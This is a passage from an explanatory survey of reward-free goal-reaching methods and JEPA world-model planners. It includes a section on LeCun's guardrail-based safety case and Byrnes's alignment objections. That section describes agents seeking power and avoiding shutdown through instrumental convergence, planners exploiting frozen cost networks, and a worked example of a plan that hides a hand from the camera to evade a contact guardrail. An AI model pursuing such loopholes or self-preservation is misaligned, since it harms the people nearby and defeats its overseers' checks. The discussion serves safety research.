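Here $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of $V$, and the reward is usually $-1$ per step until the goal. At $\tau = 0.5$, minimizing the loss makes $V$ the average over recorded outcomes. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, so $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded outcome.

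For example, suppose that from some state, one recording in ten reaches the goal in 4 steps and the others take 10. Without discounting, the average distance is 9.4, while the expectile is 7 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 4.5 at $\tau = 0.99$. The network never has to evaluate an unrecorded action. However, if an action has random results, this version of the loss doesn't distinguish better actions from lucky outcomes, so the value becomes too optimistic.

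### Transitions that go only one way

Raw latent distance is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states often isn't. If a robot can slide off a ledge in 1 step but needs 21 to get back up, the best symmetric estimate under squared error is 11 steps each way. A planner using that estimate would underestimate the danger of sliding off.

A quasimetric is a distance that may differ by direction. It is never negative, the distance from a state to itself is 0, and it obeys the triangle inequality:

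$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

The smallest number of steps between states has these properties, because going through $y$ is one of the ways to get from $x$ to $z$. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved that the converse also holds: every quasimetric is minus the optimal value function of some goal-reaching problem. Their method, QRL, uses a network that can represent only quasimetrics. With a cost of 1 per step, it solves

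$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}\big[d(s,g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded transition.}$$

If a recorded route from $s$ to $g$ has $k$ transitions, the triangle inequality keeps $d(s,g)$ at or below $k$. The shortest route sets the lowest limit, and the maximisation raises $d(s,g)$ to that limit. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. QRL finds the optimal value without Bellman backups if the environment is deterministic and the data covers the states.

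The experiment used recordings of random actions in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The scores are averages over nine goals, and perfect control scores 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with relabelled goals | 22.1 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelled goals and a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| QRL | 85.6 |

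On this simple problem, nearly all of the improvement over ordinary Q-learning came from the quasimetric network. On simulated robot arms, where actions are continuous, Q-learning with a quasimetric did poorly and QRL learned much faster.

QRL can also learn a latent dynamics model, whose error helps train the encoder along with the distance. In mazes where a hand-written controller scores about 100, a sampling planner with the exact dynamics averaged 21.5 on randomly chosen goals. Planning with QRL's value raised this to 60.7, and a policy trained on the value scored 162.9. As in the two-room example, a correct model was of limited use without a good estimate of the remaining distance.

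*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach with targets that cover several steps. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), this helps with distant goals and with joining parts of different recordings, but it can go wrong when the true values don't fit the assumed structure. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) combines quasimetrics with HIQL's method of splitting a long route into stages.

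### When a classifier is a value function

The goal classifiers used with visual foresight estimate whether an image shows success. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) instead trained a classifier $C(s,a)$ to estimate whether the agent will succeed later, using examples of success from the user and transitions from the agent's own experience. The method is called recursive classification of examples (RCE) because the classifier's output at one step becomes part of its training label for the step before.

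The examples of success have the label 1. For a recorded transition, the system computes the classifier's odds at the next step, $w = C/(1-C)$, and uses the label

$$y = \frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}.$$

If $w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the label is $0.45/1.45 = 0.31$. An ordinary classifier would label the same transition 0, even if it led straight towards success. After training, the odds satisfy

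$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right].$$

This is a Bellman equation in which the probability of success replaces the reward. The odds are a Q-function, so one network serves as both the goal classifier and the value function, which earlier systems kept separate.

With 200 examples of success per task, RCE outperformed VICE and other methods that learn a reward first on all seven manipulation tasks tested. Only RCE made progress on picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail. It also learned to reach for objects whose sizes differed from those in the examples. Every method failed on image versions of the harder tasks.

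RCE needs an assumption about how the user found the examples. If a person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor, the method treats the higher shelf as a more successful result, although the person may just have found it easier to reach.

RCE learns one task at a time. Contrastive reinforcement learning extends the idea to any goal by using the recordings themselves as examples. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier on triples of a state, an action and a possible future state. In positive examples, the future state comes from later in the same trajectory, with sooner states more likely. In negative examples, it comes from a random point in the data. The classifier's score $f$ is the inner product of two learned vectors, one for the state and action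 and one for the future state, and at the optimum

$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{Q^\pi(s,a,g)}{p(g)}.$$

$Q^\pi$ is the discounted probability of being at $g$ in the future, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is among the random states. If $g$ makes up 1% of random states but 5% of the states that follow an action, the ratio of $Q^\pi$ to $p(g)$ is 5. If $g$ makes up 0.5% of the states that follow another action, the ratio is 0.5. Since $p(g)$ is the same for both actions, dividing by it doesn't change their ranking.

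The method's main weakness is that the classifier learns the value of whatever policy collected the data (hence the superscript $\pi$), which may be far from the optimal value. Regression on elapsed time has the same weakness. On the MountainCar recordings, contrastive learning scored 53.8 over the nine goals, compared with 85.6 for QRL. The gap should shrink if the agent can keep collecting data with an improved policy, as it does in Eysenbach and colleagues' full algorithm.

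### Turning a reward function into a vector

All these values concern reaching a state, but a person might also want a robot to keep moving at a certain speed, or to reach one place while avoiding another. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed forward-backward representations, which are learned without rewards and can then be used with any reward function.

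The method relies on the successor measure, $M^\pi(s,a,s')$. This is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. The Q-function for any reward is then a weighted sum:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

If the agent can expect 3 discounted visits to the kitchen and 1 to the hall, a reward of 1 for the kitchen and $-2$ for the hall gives a value of 1. A different reward changes how much each visit counts but not the expected number of discounted visits.

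A table of visits for every policy would be far too large, so two networks approximate it. The forward network $F$ describes where a state and action lead, and the backward network $B$ describes how to get to a state. A vector $z$ of $d$ numbers selects the policy:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the data. Once somebody provides a reward function, the system computes its task vector by averaging over recorded states:

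$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

Substituting the approximation of $M$ into the sum for $Q$ gives $Q_r^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ picks the action that maximises this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function, which is the condition for an optimal policy.

For a single goal state, $z_r$ is simply $B(g)$, and subtracting a multiple of $B$ for a forbidden state tells the agent to avoid it. Training draws random values of $z$. Write $k_z(s,a,s')$ for the prediction $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$, and $a'$ for the action that $\pi_z$ picks in $s_{t+1}$. The loss is

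$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(k_z(s_t,a_t,s') - \gamma\,\bar k_z(s_{t+1},a',s')\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big].$$

The squared term pulls the prediction for a random state $s'$ from the data toward the discounted prediction one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the state that came next. The bar marks a prediction made by slowly updated copies of the networks.

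Like a world model, such a system learns what follows from actions, but it doesn't predict a sequence of states and needs no search at test time. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested it on 13 simulated tasks. With good exploration data, it reached 85% of the performance of an agent trained on the same data with the task's rewards.

The number $d$ limits which rewards the system can handle. Touati and Ollivier point out that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. If $B$ does not encode the flickering lamps in the value-equivalence example, no task vector can represent the task of having the robot wait for the third lamp.

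In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With a smaller $d$, the error can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also found that training failed to converge on a problem with only three states. The networks define the policy, and the policy determines what the networks should predict, so the prediction targets change as the networks train.

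One-step FB, a variant of FB, learns the successor measure of the policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once. It lacks FB's guarantee of an optimal policy but scored 24% higher on average across ten groups of tasks. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a simulated four-legged robot and fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker. Methods that learn an explicit distance did better than either version in several goal-reaching tasks with direct state readings.

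Researchers now call systems of this kind behavioural foundation models. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses forward-backward training to control a humanoid robot, which can imitate a movement or pursue a reward without retraining. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) also counts TD-JEPA, which predicts long-term latents for many policies, among these models. A simpler objective may be enough to learn the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the next latent, as a JEPA does, and adds a term that keeps the latents from collapsing. This method is competitive with those that estimate successor measures.

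### Reward-free data and a reward-based objective

MBOLD is reward-free in the sense that nobody scored outcomes for a task. The user expresses a preference only through the goal image. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses "reward-free" in the same sense to describe transition data and the training that comes before a task.

MBOLD is also reward-based, because its Q-function maximises a discounted return and its planner follows that Q-function. A method can be reward-based even when no reward appears in its code. For example, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, when the classifier treats every state separately, RCE's average update is equivalent to value iteration with the probability of success as the reward.

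How an objective is built can also favour some outcomes over others without any labels. MBOLD's hard negatives make the distance depend more on objects and less on the arm. When a goal involved moving an object, they improved the placement of the objects but reduced the share of trials in which the arm ended within 5 cm of its position in the goal image from 83% to 64%. BFM-Zero learns partly from recordings of human movement, which contain no rewards but steer its policies towards human-like movement.

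## 2022 to 2026: The argument over fixed costs and trainable critics

The designer of an objective can also use it to rule out actions such as hitting someone. Yann LeCun bases a safety claim on this. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he proposed the architecture from which JEPA planners such as LeWM descend. Those planners use no rewards, but the original design includes a hard-wired cost and a learned value function.

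### A cost with a fixed part and a learned part

The proposed agent has a perception module (the encoder), a world model, an actor that searches for actions, a short-term memory, a cost module and a configurator. The cost module gives every state a number, and the agent tries to keep that number low:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad \mathrm{IC}(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(s) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

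A designer writes the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. For a robot, its terms might respond to a low battery, extreme heat or too much force on the arm. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity, enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

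TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The memory stores states with their times and intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training takes a stored state $s_\tau$ and the cost recorded $\delta$ steps later, and minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose a robot drives past its charger and its battery runs out three steps later, which raises the intrinsic cost (IC) from 0 to 5. With $\delta = 3$, the critic learns to predict the cost of 5 when the robot passes the charger. A planner that looks only one step ahead can then avoid passing it. LeCun notes that a critic could also predict the discounted sum of future costs. If the reward is $-\mathrm{IC}$, that critic is a value function with its sign reversed.

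The actor plans by MPC, usually by minimising the sum of $C(s)$ over the predicted states. If the critic already predicts a sum of future costs, adding up its predictions counts some of those costs more than once. TD-MPC avoids this by adding its value only at the last step.

The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so one agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. It also adjusts the encoder and the world model to the task. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

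He considers the design closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent must try actions to learn how they affect it. The intrinsic cost is a function inside the agent, so the agent can evaluate it on imagined states and compute its gradient. Most of the system's parameters learn by predicting observations, so reward plays "a relatively minor role". But in the paper's design, gradients of the cost can also train the world model and the encoder, as well as guide planning. The costs could therefore shape the latents, as rewards do in TD-MPC.

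### What the JEPA planners have built

LeWM and PLDM implement about half of this design.

| Part of the 2022 design | In LeWM and PLDM |
|---|---|
| Encoder and world model | Yes, at a single time scale |
| Search for actions | Yes |
| Cost for the current task | Yes, the raw latent distance to a goal image |
| Intrinsic cost | No |
| Critic | No |
| Configurator | No, a person or script picks the goal image |
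| Memory of states and their costs | No |

DINO-WM is a planner that uses goal images. Its diagram in the slides for *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, shows only one cost, the distance between the last predicted latent and the target. V-JEPA 2-AC also plans toward goal images, on real robot arms.

These planners use a simple distance in place of the 2022 design's critic. As in the two-room example, that distance can mislead them when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon. Destrade and colleagues have since trained a value function into a JEPA, which supplies part of the missing critic.

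### LeCun's case for safety by design

The 2022 paper says little about safety. It requires an immutable intrinsic cost to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". It also warns that a configurator with too much freedom over this cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any guardrail terms for safety. In the paper's equations, a guardrail term with a weight of zero has no effect even if its code never changes, so the designer has to fix its weight as well.

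In his talks, LeCun made the stronger claim that guardrail objectives can make a system "safe by construction". The Harvard slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describe guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and separate them from the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal. The planner minimises both and applies the guardrails to every predicted state. In a hierarchical version, where a long-range planner sets subgoals for a short-range one, guardrails apply at every level.

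In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models rely on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to do, while a planner can predict the result of a particular action and reject that action before taking it. Brown University (2026) reports his view that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous. He also argued in 2022 that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours and holds up better in unexpected conditions, because the agent can find new ways to satisfy it.

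The 2026 slides still include guardrails but describe them more modestly, as objectives that "implement safety constraints". The slides recommend replacing reinforcement learning with MPC, except when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome and the world model or critic needs adjusting. Learned values therefore still have a place in LeCun's design. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives a different reason to expect people to stay in control of AI systems: they will keep telling the systems what to work on and will "still be their boss".

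LeCun's Harvard slides list two unsolved problems on which the claim depends: how to learn cost modules, and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is uncertain. In the slides, he proposes solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxed systems and compares designing objectives to making laws. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of flying and thinks major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), he has also likened worrying about superhuman AI alignment today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

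### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves the open problem of writing a suitable intrinsic cost. That cost would have to give strong reason to expect a system that people can control or that cares about human welfare, and that can still do advanced research.

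Byrnes first argues that some of LeCun's suggested terms would make an agent harder to control. An agent that wants to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and removing all three terms wouldn't be enough anyway, because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence.

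LeCun writes in his Harvard slides that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate. This doesn't answer the argument that control is useful as a means to other ends, which doesn't depend on such a desire. That argument does require an agent that plans far ahead and can take many kinds of action. LeWM meets neither condition, because it only chooses 25 steps of block-pushing.

Byrnes also doubts that the terms for kindness would work. The paper doesn't explain how to build them, so he describes one possible version and says it is a guess.

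1. Record video from the robot's camera.
2. Ask people to score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are happy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain.
3. Combine the answers into one score, with pain counting against it, and train a network to predict that score from a frame.
4. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

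The frozen network has to score situations unlike the ones people scored. A robot could get almost perfect scores on all five questions by keeping people on drugs that made them happy and grateful. The critic adds a second source of error because it has to predict the network's output for plans unlike anything the agent has experienced.

Planning makes both errors more harmful, because a planner can exploit them just as robots exploited the mistakes of goal classifiers. VICE kept correcting its classifier, but a designer who makes the cost immutable can't do that, so freezing a cost network stops it from getting worse but also preserves its mistakes.

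An engineer could penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks this idea may have promise, but he expects the obvious versions to stop an AI from learning new things or doing research.

### Costs that read latents

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost wouldn't receive raw video. In LeCun's design, its input is either the encoder's estimate of the current state or a state predicted by the world model. A cost computed from these latent states might ignore the video textures that could fool a network trained on pixels.

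Byrnes replied that this might make the first error less severe but wouldn't remove either error. It could also make labelling harder. People can say whether a video frame shows someone in pain, but a latent might also reflect which aspect of the scene the AI is attending to. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the correct label could depend on which of those states the latent represents.

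He also asked how an immutable cost could work when the latents it takes as input keep changing as the encoder learns. For example, suppose each latent has two numbers and the fixed cost is the first of them. A state where someone is in pain, with latent $(2, 0)$, then has a cost of 2. If retraining rotates all the latents by 90 degrees, the same state's latent becomes $(0, 2)$ and its cost falls to 0, although the cost function is unchanged.

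LeWM's training wouldn't prevent such a rotation. Its loss combines the prediction error with SIGReg, a term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Rotating all the latents, and the predictor with them, leaves both parts of the loss unchanged. Distances also stay the same, so planning to a goal image would still work, but the fixed cost would fail. This problem would arise if an agent kept training its encoder after deployment, but not while the encoder stays frozen, as it does when LeWM plans.

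Another commenter argued that immutability is a matter of degree. The world model could learn so slowly that engineers had time to update the costs and the tools for interpreting latents. The commenter suggested that the model's higher levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. This would limit drift but give up much of the quick adaptation that LeCun wants.

The same commenter thought that a modified architecture might be alignable, and proposed an "altruism controller". This module would learn how much the costs for people's welfare usually contribute to a plan, compared with those for power, resources and similar aims. If the second group contributed more than usual, the agent would reconsider the plan at a higher level. The commenter acknowledged that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it. The controller would also rely on the same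 costs as the planner, so a network's errors in judging people's happiness would affect both.

Others suggested training a network on unlabeled video and then fitting a small classifier to a modest number of examples of human feelings. Byrnes said that he had already assumed engineers would pretrain this way, and that the hard problems were different ones.

### A planner with one goal image and one guardrail

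Imagine a robot arm that has to move a cup across a table while a person's hand rests in between. The goal image shows the cup on the far side. An engineer adds a guardrail $g$, a network that outputs 1 if a predicted latent shows the arm touching the hand and 0 otherwise. The planner minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{H} g(\hat z_t), \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

The planner considers four plans, with invented costs.

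| Plan | Goal cost | Steps of contact, according to the guardrail | Actual steps of contact | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, hitting the hand | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Around the hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the cup where it is | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Straight across, with the arm hiding the hand from the camera | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With only the first three plans, the robot goes around the hand. Without the guardrail it would go straight across, because the final image looks the same whether or not the arm hit anything on the way. The guardrail supplies information that the goal image can't, without retraining the world model.

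The fourth plan has the lowest cost, and the robot hits the hand. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the guardrail outputs 0 for this plan and any multiple of 0 is 0. A more thorough search only makes the planner more likely to find such a plan.

The weight $\lambda$ matters when the guardrail works but there is no way around the hand. Going straight across has a cost of $3\lambda$ and leaving the cup has a cost of 16, so the robot hits the hand if $\lambda$ is below about 5.3. Adding a contact term to the cost penalizes contact but doesn't forbid it. The engineer could instead discard every plan with any predicted contact, which would solve the weighting problem but still allow the fourth plan.

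A perfect guardrail could also fail because of the world model. If the recordings contain no collisions with hands, the model may wrongly predict that the arm will pass a hand without touching it. If the collision comes after the last predicted step, only a critic can include it in the plan's estimated cost. The critic learns from stored costs, so it needs either real collisions or accurately imagined ones.

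The architecture does provide some control. The planner checks predicted states before it acts, and engineers can add or test a cost without retraining the model. Byrnes also sees an advantage in knowing which part of a system is the world model and which is the critic, because researchers can then design interventions for each. But the architecture only makes the planner follow its costs. Whether that keeps the person's hand safe depends on what the guardrail detects, how much weight it has and how accurate the predictions are.

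Using LeCun's trial and error, engineers could discover the fourth plan by testing the robot with a dummy hand, and they might then fix the problem by adding a second camera. Byrnes doubts this would work for a much more capable system, because he doesn't expect engineers to be able to patch such failures easily even when they can reproduce them. He thinks researchers should solve the intrinsic cost problem before continuing with the rest of the programme.

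## 2024 to 2026: Planning to goal images returns

Visual foresight relied on clicked pixels and classifiers because comparing predicted frames with a goal image pixel by pixel guided the robot poorly. From 2024, researchers returned to goal images, but used simple distances between latents instead of pixels. This only works if the latents encode where things are, and a model trained without rewards or image reconstruction can easily fail to learn that information.

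### Latent collapse

A JEPA's predictor learns to predict the next frame's latent. If the encoder also trains on the prediction error, it can bring that error to zero by giving every image the same latent, which the predictor then only has to output. This failure, called collapse, would make planning impossible because every predicted latent would match the goal's. All 300 of LeWM's candidate plans would have a goal cost of zero, so CEM could not rank them.

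Reconstructing images prevents collapse in Dreamer, and predicting reward and value prevents it in TD-MPC. JEPA planners do neither. Some use a frozen encoder trained on other images, so the predictor's targets can't change. Others train the encoder and predictor together and add a regulariser, a loss term that makes the latents vary.

### DINO-WM plans with frozen features

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 384 features. A transformer learns to predict the next frame's patch features from recent patch features and actions. At test time, CEM searches for the actions that minimise the squared distance between the last predicted features and those of the goal image.

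The researchers trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same reward-free recordings as DINO-WM, and all three systems planned with MPC. The table gives success rates over 50 pairs of start and goal. The last two rows keep DINO-WM's method but replace its patches with a single vector for the whole image, taken from DINOv2 or from ResNet-18, an older image network.

| Model | Maze | Two rooms with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T |
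|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 without rewards | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 without rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM with one DINOv2 vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINO-WM with one ResNet-18 vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

DreamerV3 did slightly better at navigation, but DINO-WM did much better with the arm and at pushing. It was also better at arranging a rope and gathering loose particles into a square.

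The comparison fairly tests which of these models can learn from recordings without rewards, but it doesn't fairly test TD-MPC2 as designed, because without rewards its latents lose their main protection against collapse. Zhou and colleagues attribute its failure to the missing reward signal. They don't report whether its latents collapsed, but collapse would produce its score of zero on every task. The test didn't include a regulariser like the ones JEPAs use, which might have prevented any collapse.

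DreamerV3 could still learn from reconstructing images, which fits the earlier finding that its latents depend mostly on reconstruction. But its encoder learned only from the recordings for each task, whereas DINOv2 had already trained on about 124 million images, according to Maes and colleagues. The last two rows of the table show how much the encoder matters. With ResNet-18, DINO-WM did worse than DreamerV3 on all four tasks in the table, so its advantage at pushing comes largely from DINOv2's patch features. The experiment doesn't show that removing rewards improves a world model.

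DINO-WM also needs enough recordings. On Push-T, it succeeded 8% of the time with 200 recordings and 92% with 18,500. Push-T avoids one problem that visual foresight had. Success requires both the block and the pusher to match the goal image, so an objective that gives weight to the pusher's position measures part of the task.

### Real robot arms and a sequence of goal images

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies a similar method to real robots. Its encoder has a billion parameters and learned from 22 million videos and images. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the camera image and the arm's position and movement as input. Its planner minimizes the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent and the goal image's latent.

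The researchers call the robot video "unlabeled" because they used no information about rewards, the task being attempted or whether the robot succeeded. The recordings include successes and failures. The model did use the recorded gripper positions, from which the researchers computed the actions.

The researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded actions. Octo had trained on more than a million robot trajectories, and the researchers trained it further with hindsight relabelling so that it could follow goal images. The table shows averages over ten trials in each laboratory.

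| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Scores are higher for picking up and placing than for grasping, even though a robot has to grasp an object before it can place it, so the scores don't rank the tasks by difficulty. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC also worked better overall than planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, and took 16 seconds per action instead of 4 minutes.

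The pick-and-place tasks needed more than a single image of the finished arrangement, so the robot received three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It pursued them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively, moving on whether or not it had reached the current goal. The images identify useful intermediate states, as a value function would, but a person supplies them. According to *V-JEPA 2*, doing the tasks without these subgoals would require planning further ahead.

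The robot's base was often out of the camera's view, so the model had to infer which way a movement command would take the arm. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

### PLDM and reinforcement learning on the same data

PLDM trains its encoder and predictor together. To prevent collapse, Sobal and colleagues add five terms to the prediction loss:

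- a variance term, which makes each number in the latent differ between recordings
- a covariance term, which discourages different numbers from carrying the same information
- a second variance term, which makes the latents change over time
- a smoothness term, which keeps consecutive latents close together
- an inverse-dynamics term, which trains a small network to work out the action from two consecutive latents

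In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model in two rooms whose wall moved between episodes. The model succeeded 97% of the time, but only 1% without the inverse-dynamics term. A likely reason is that the encoder can satisfy the prediction and variance losses by recording only the wall, which differs between episodes and is easy to predict within one, but doesn't show where the agent is. The inverse-dynamics term trains the network to infer the action from the latents, which requires them to record the agent's movement.

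To find out when planning works better than reinforcement learning on recordings without rewards, the PLDM study also compared PLDM with five methods on 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks. Three learn goal-conditioned values: GCIQL (based on implicit Q-learning), HIQL and contrastive reinforcement learning. HILP learns latents whose distances approximate the number of steps between states, and trains a policy to move in any direction through the latent space. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning imitates recorded actions that led to a goal.

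The table shows success rates for reaching the other room. Each dataset has 3 million transitions, but no recording in the second one passes through the door.

| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 89% | 15% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

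With plenty of good data, all five alternatives beat PLDM. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from good routes because it uses them only to learn what actions do, while the other methods can also learn from them which actions to choose. HILP was clearly best at combining recordings from the two rooms. PLDM came second, but its lead over HIQL is uncertain because HIQL's results varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs.

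PLDM did better when data was scarce and reached nearly 50% success with only a few thousand transitions. PLDM and HILP also performed best when trained on recordings of random movements that rarely took the agent far. These recordings still show what each action does, but they contain few examples of reaching distant goals for a goal-conditioned policy to learn from. Policies trained on 16-step recordings had the same problem, since the longest routes take about 90 steps.

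The methods differed most on new mazes. After training on only five layouts, PLDM could navigate unfamiliar ones, while the other methods failed. On a single familiar layout, every method had scored at least 97%. A policy has to learn which way to go in each maze, whereas a planner can find the route if its model has learned how walls block movement. PLDM's network may also have helped, because its latents kept the maze's two-dimensional layout.

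PLDM took 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as GCIQL, which took 0.12 seconds. Reinforcement learning is therefore the better choice when the agent has to react quickly, and also in a familiar environment with plenty of good recordings. All of these results come from simulated navigation, and Sobal and colleagues note that they may not carry over to physical robots.

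### LeWorldModel needs only two loss terms

LeWM, introduced in March 2026, also trains its encoder and predictor together, but replaces PLDM's five additional terms with one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

$Z$ is a batch of latents, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1. SIGReg penalises latents that don't follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction. Testing this directly is difficult with 192 dimensions, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions $u_m$ and tests the resulting numbers one direction at a time:

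$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m), \qquad T(h) = \int w(t)\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt.$$

The average of $e^{ith_n}$ over the $N$ projected numbers is their empirical characteristic function, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ sets how much each value of $t$ counts. A distribution that is Gaussian in every direction is Gaussian overall, so in the limit of many directions and samples, the penalty is zero only for the intended distribution.

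For example, if all the latents collapse to zero, the average is 1 for every $t$, whereas the Gaussian function is 0.61 at $t=1$ and 0.14 at $t=2$. The loss penalizes this difference, and it penalizes collapse to any other point at least as much, so the encoder can't get a low total loss by ignoring its images.

CEM plans by minimising the raw latent distance, $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$, and uses neither loss term. Training does not make this distance match the number of steps to a goal.

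In tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWM reached 96% on Push-T, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It also did better than both with a two-joint arm, while DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. LeWM's main advantage over DINO-WM is that it plans up to 48 times as fast. It represents a frame with 192 numbers instead of about 75,000.

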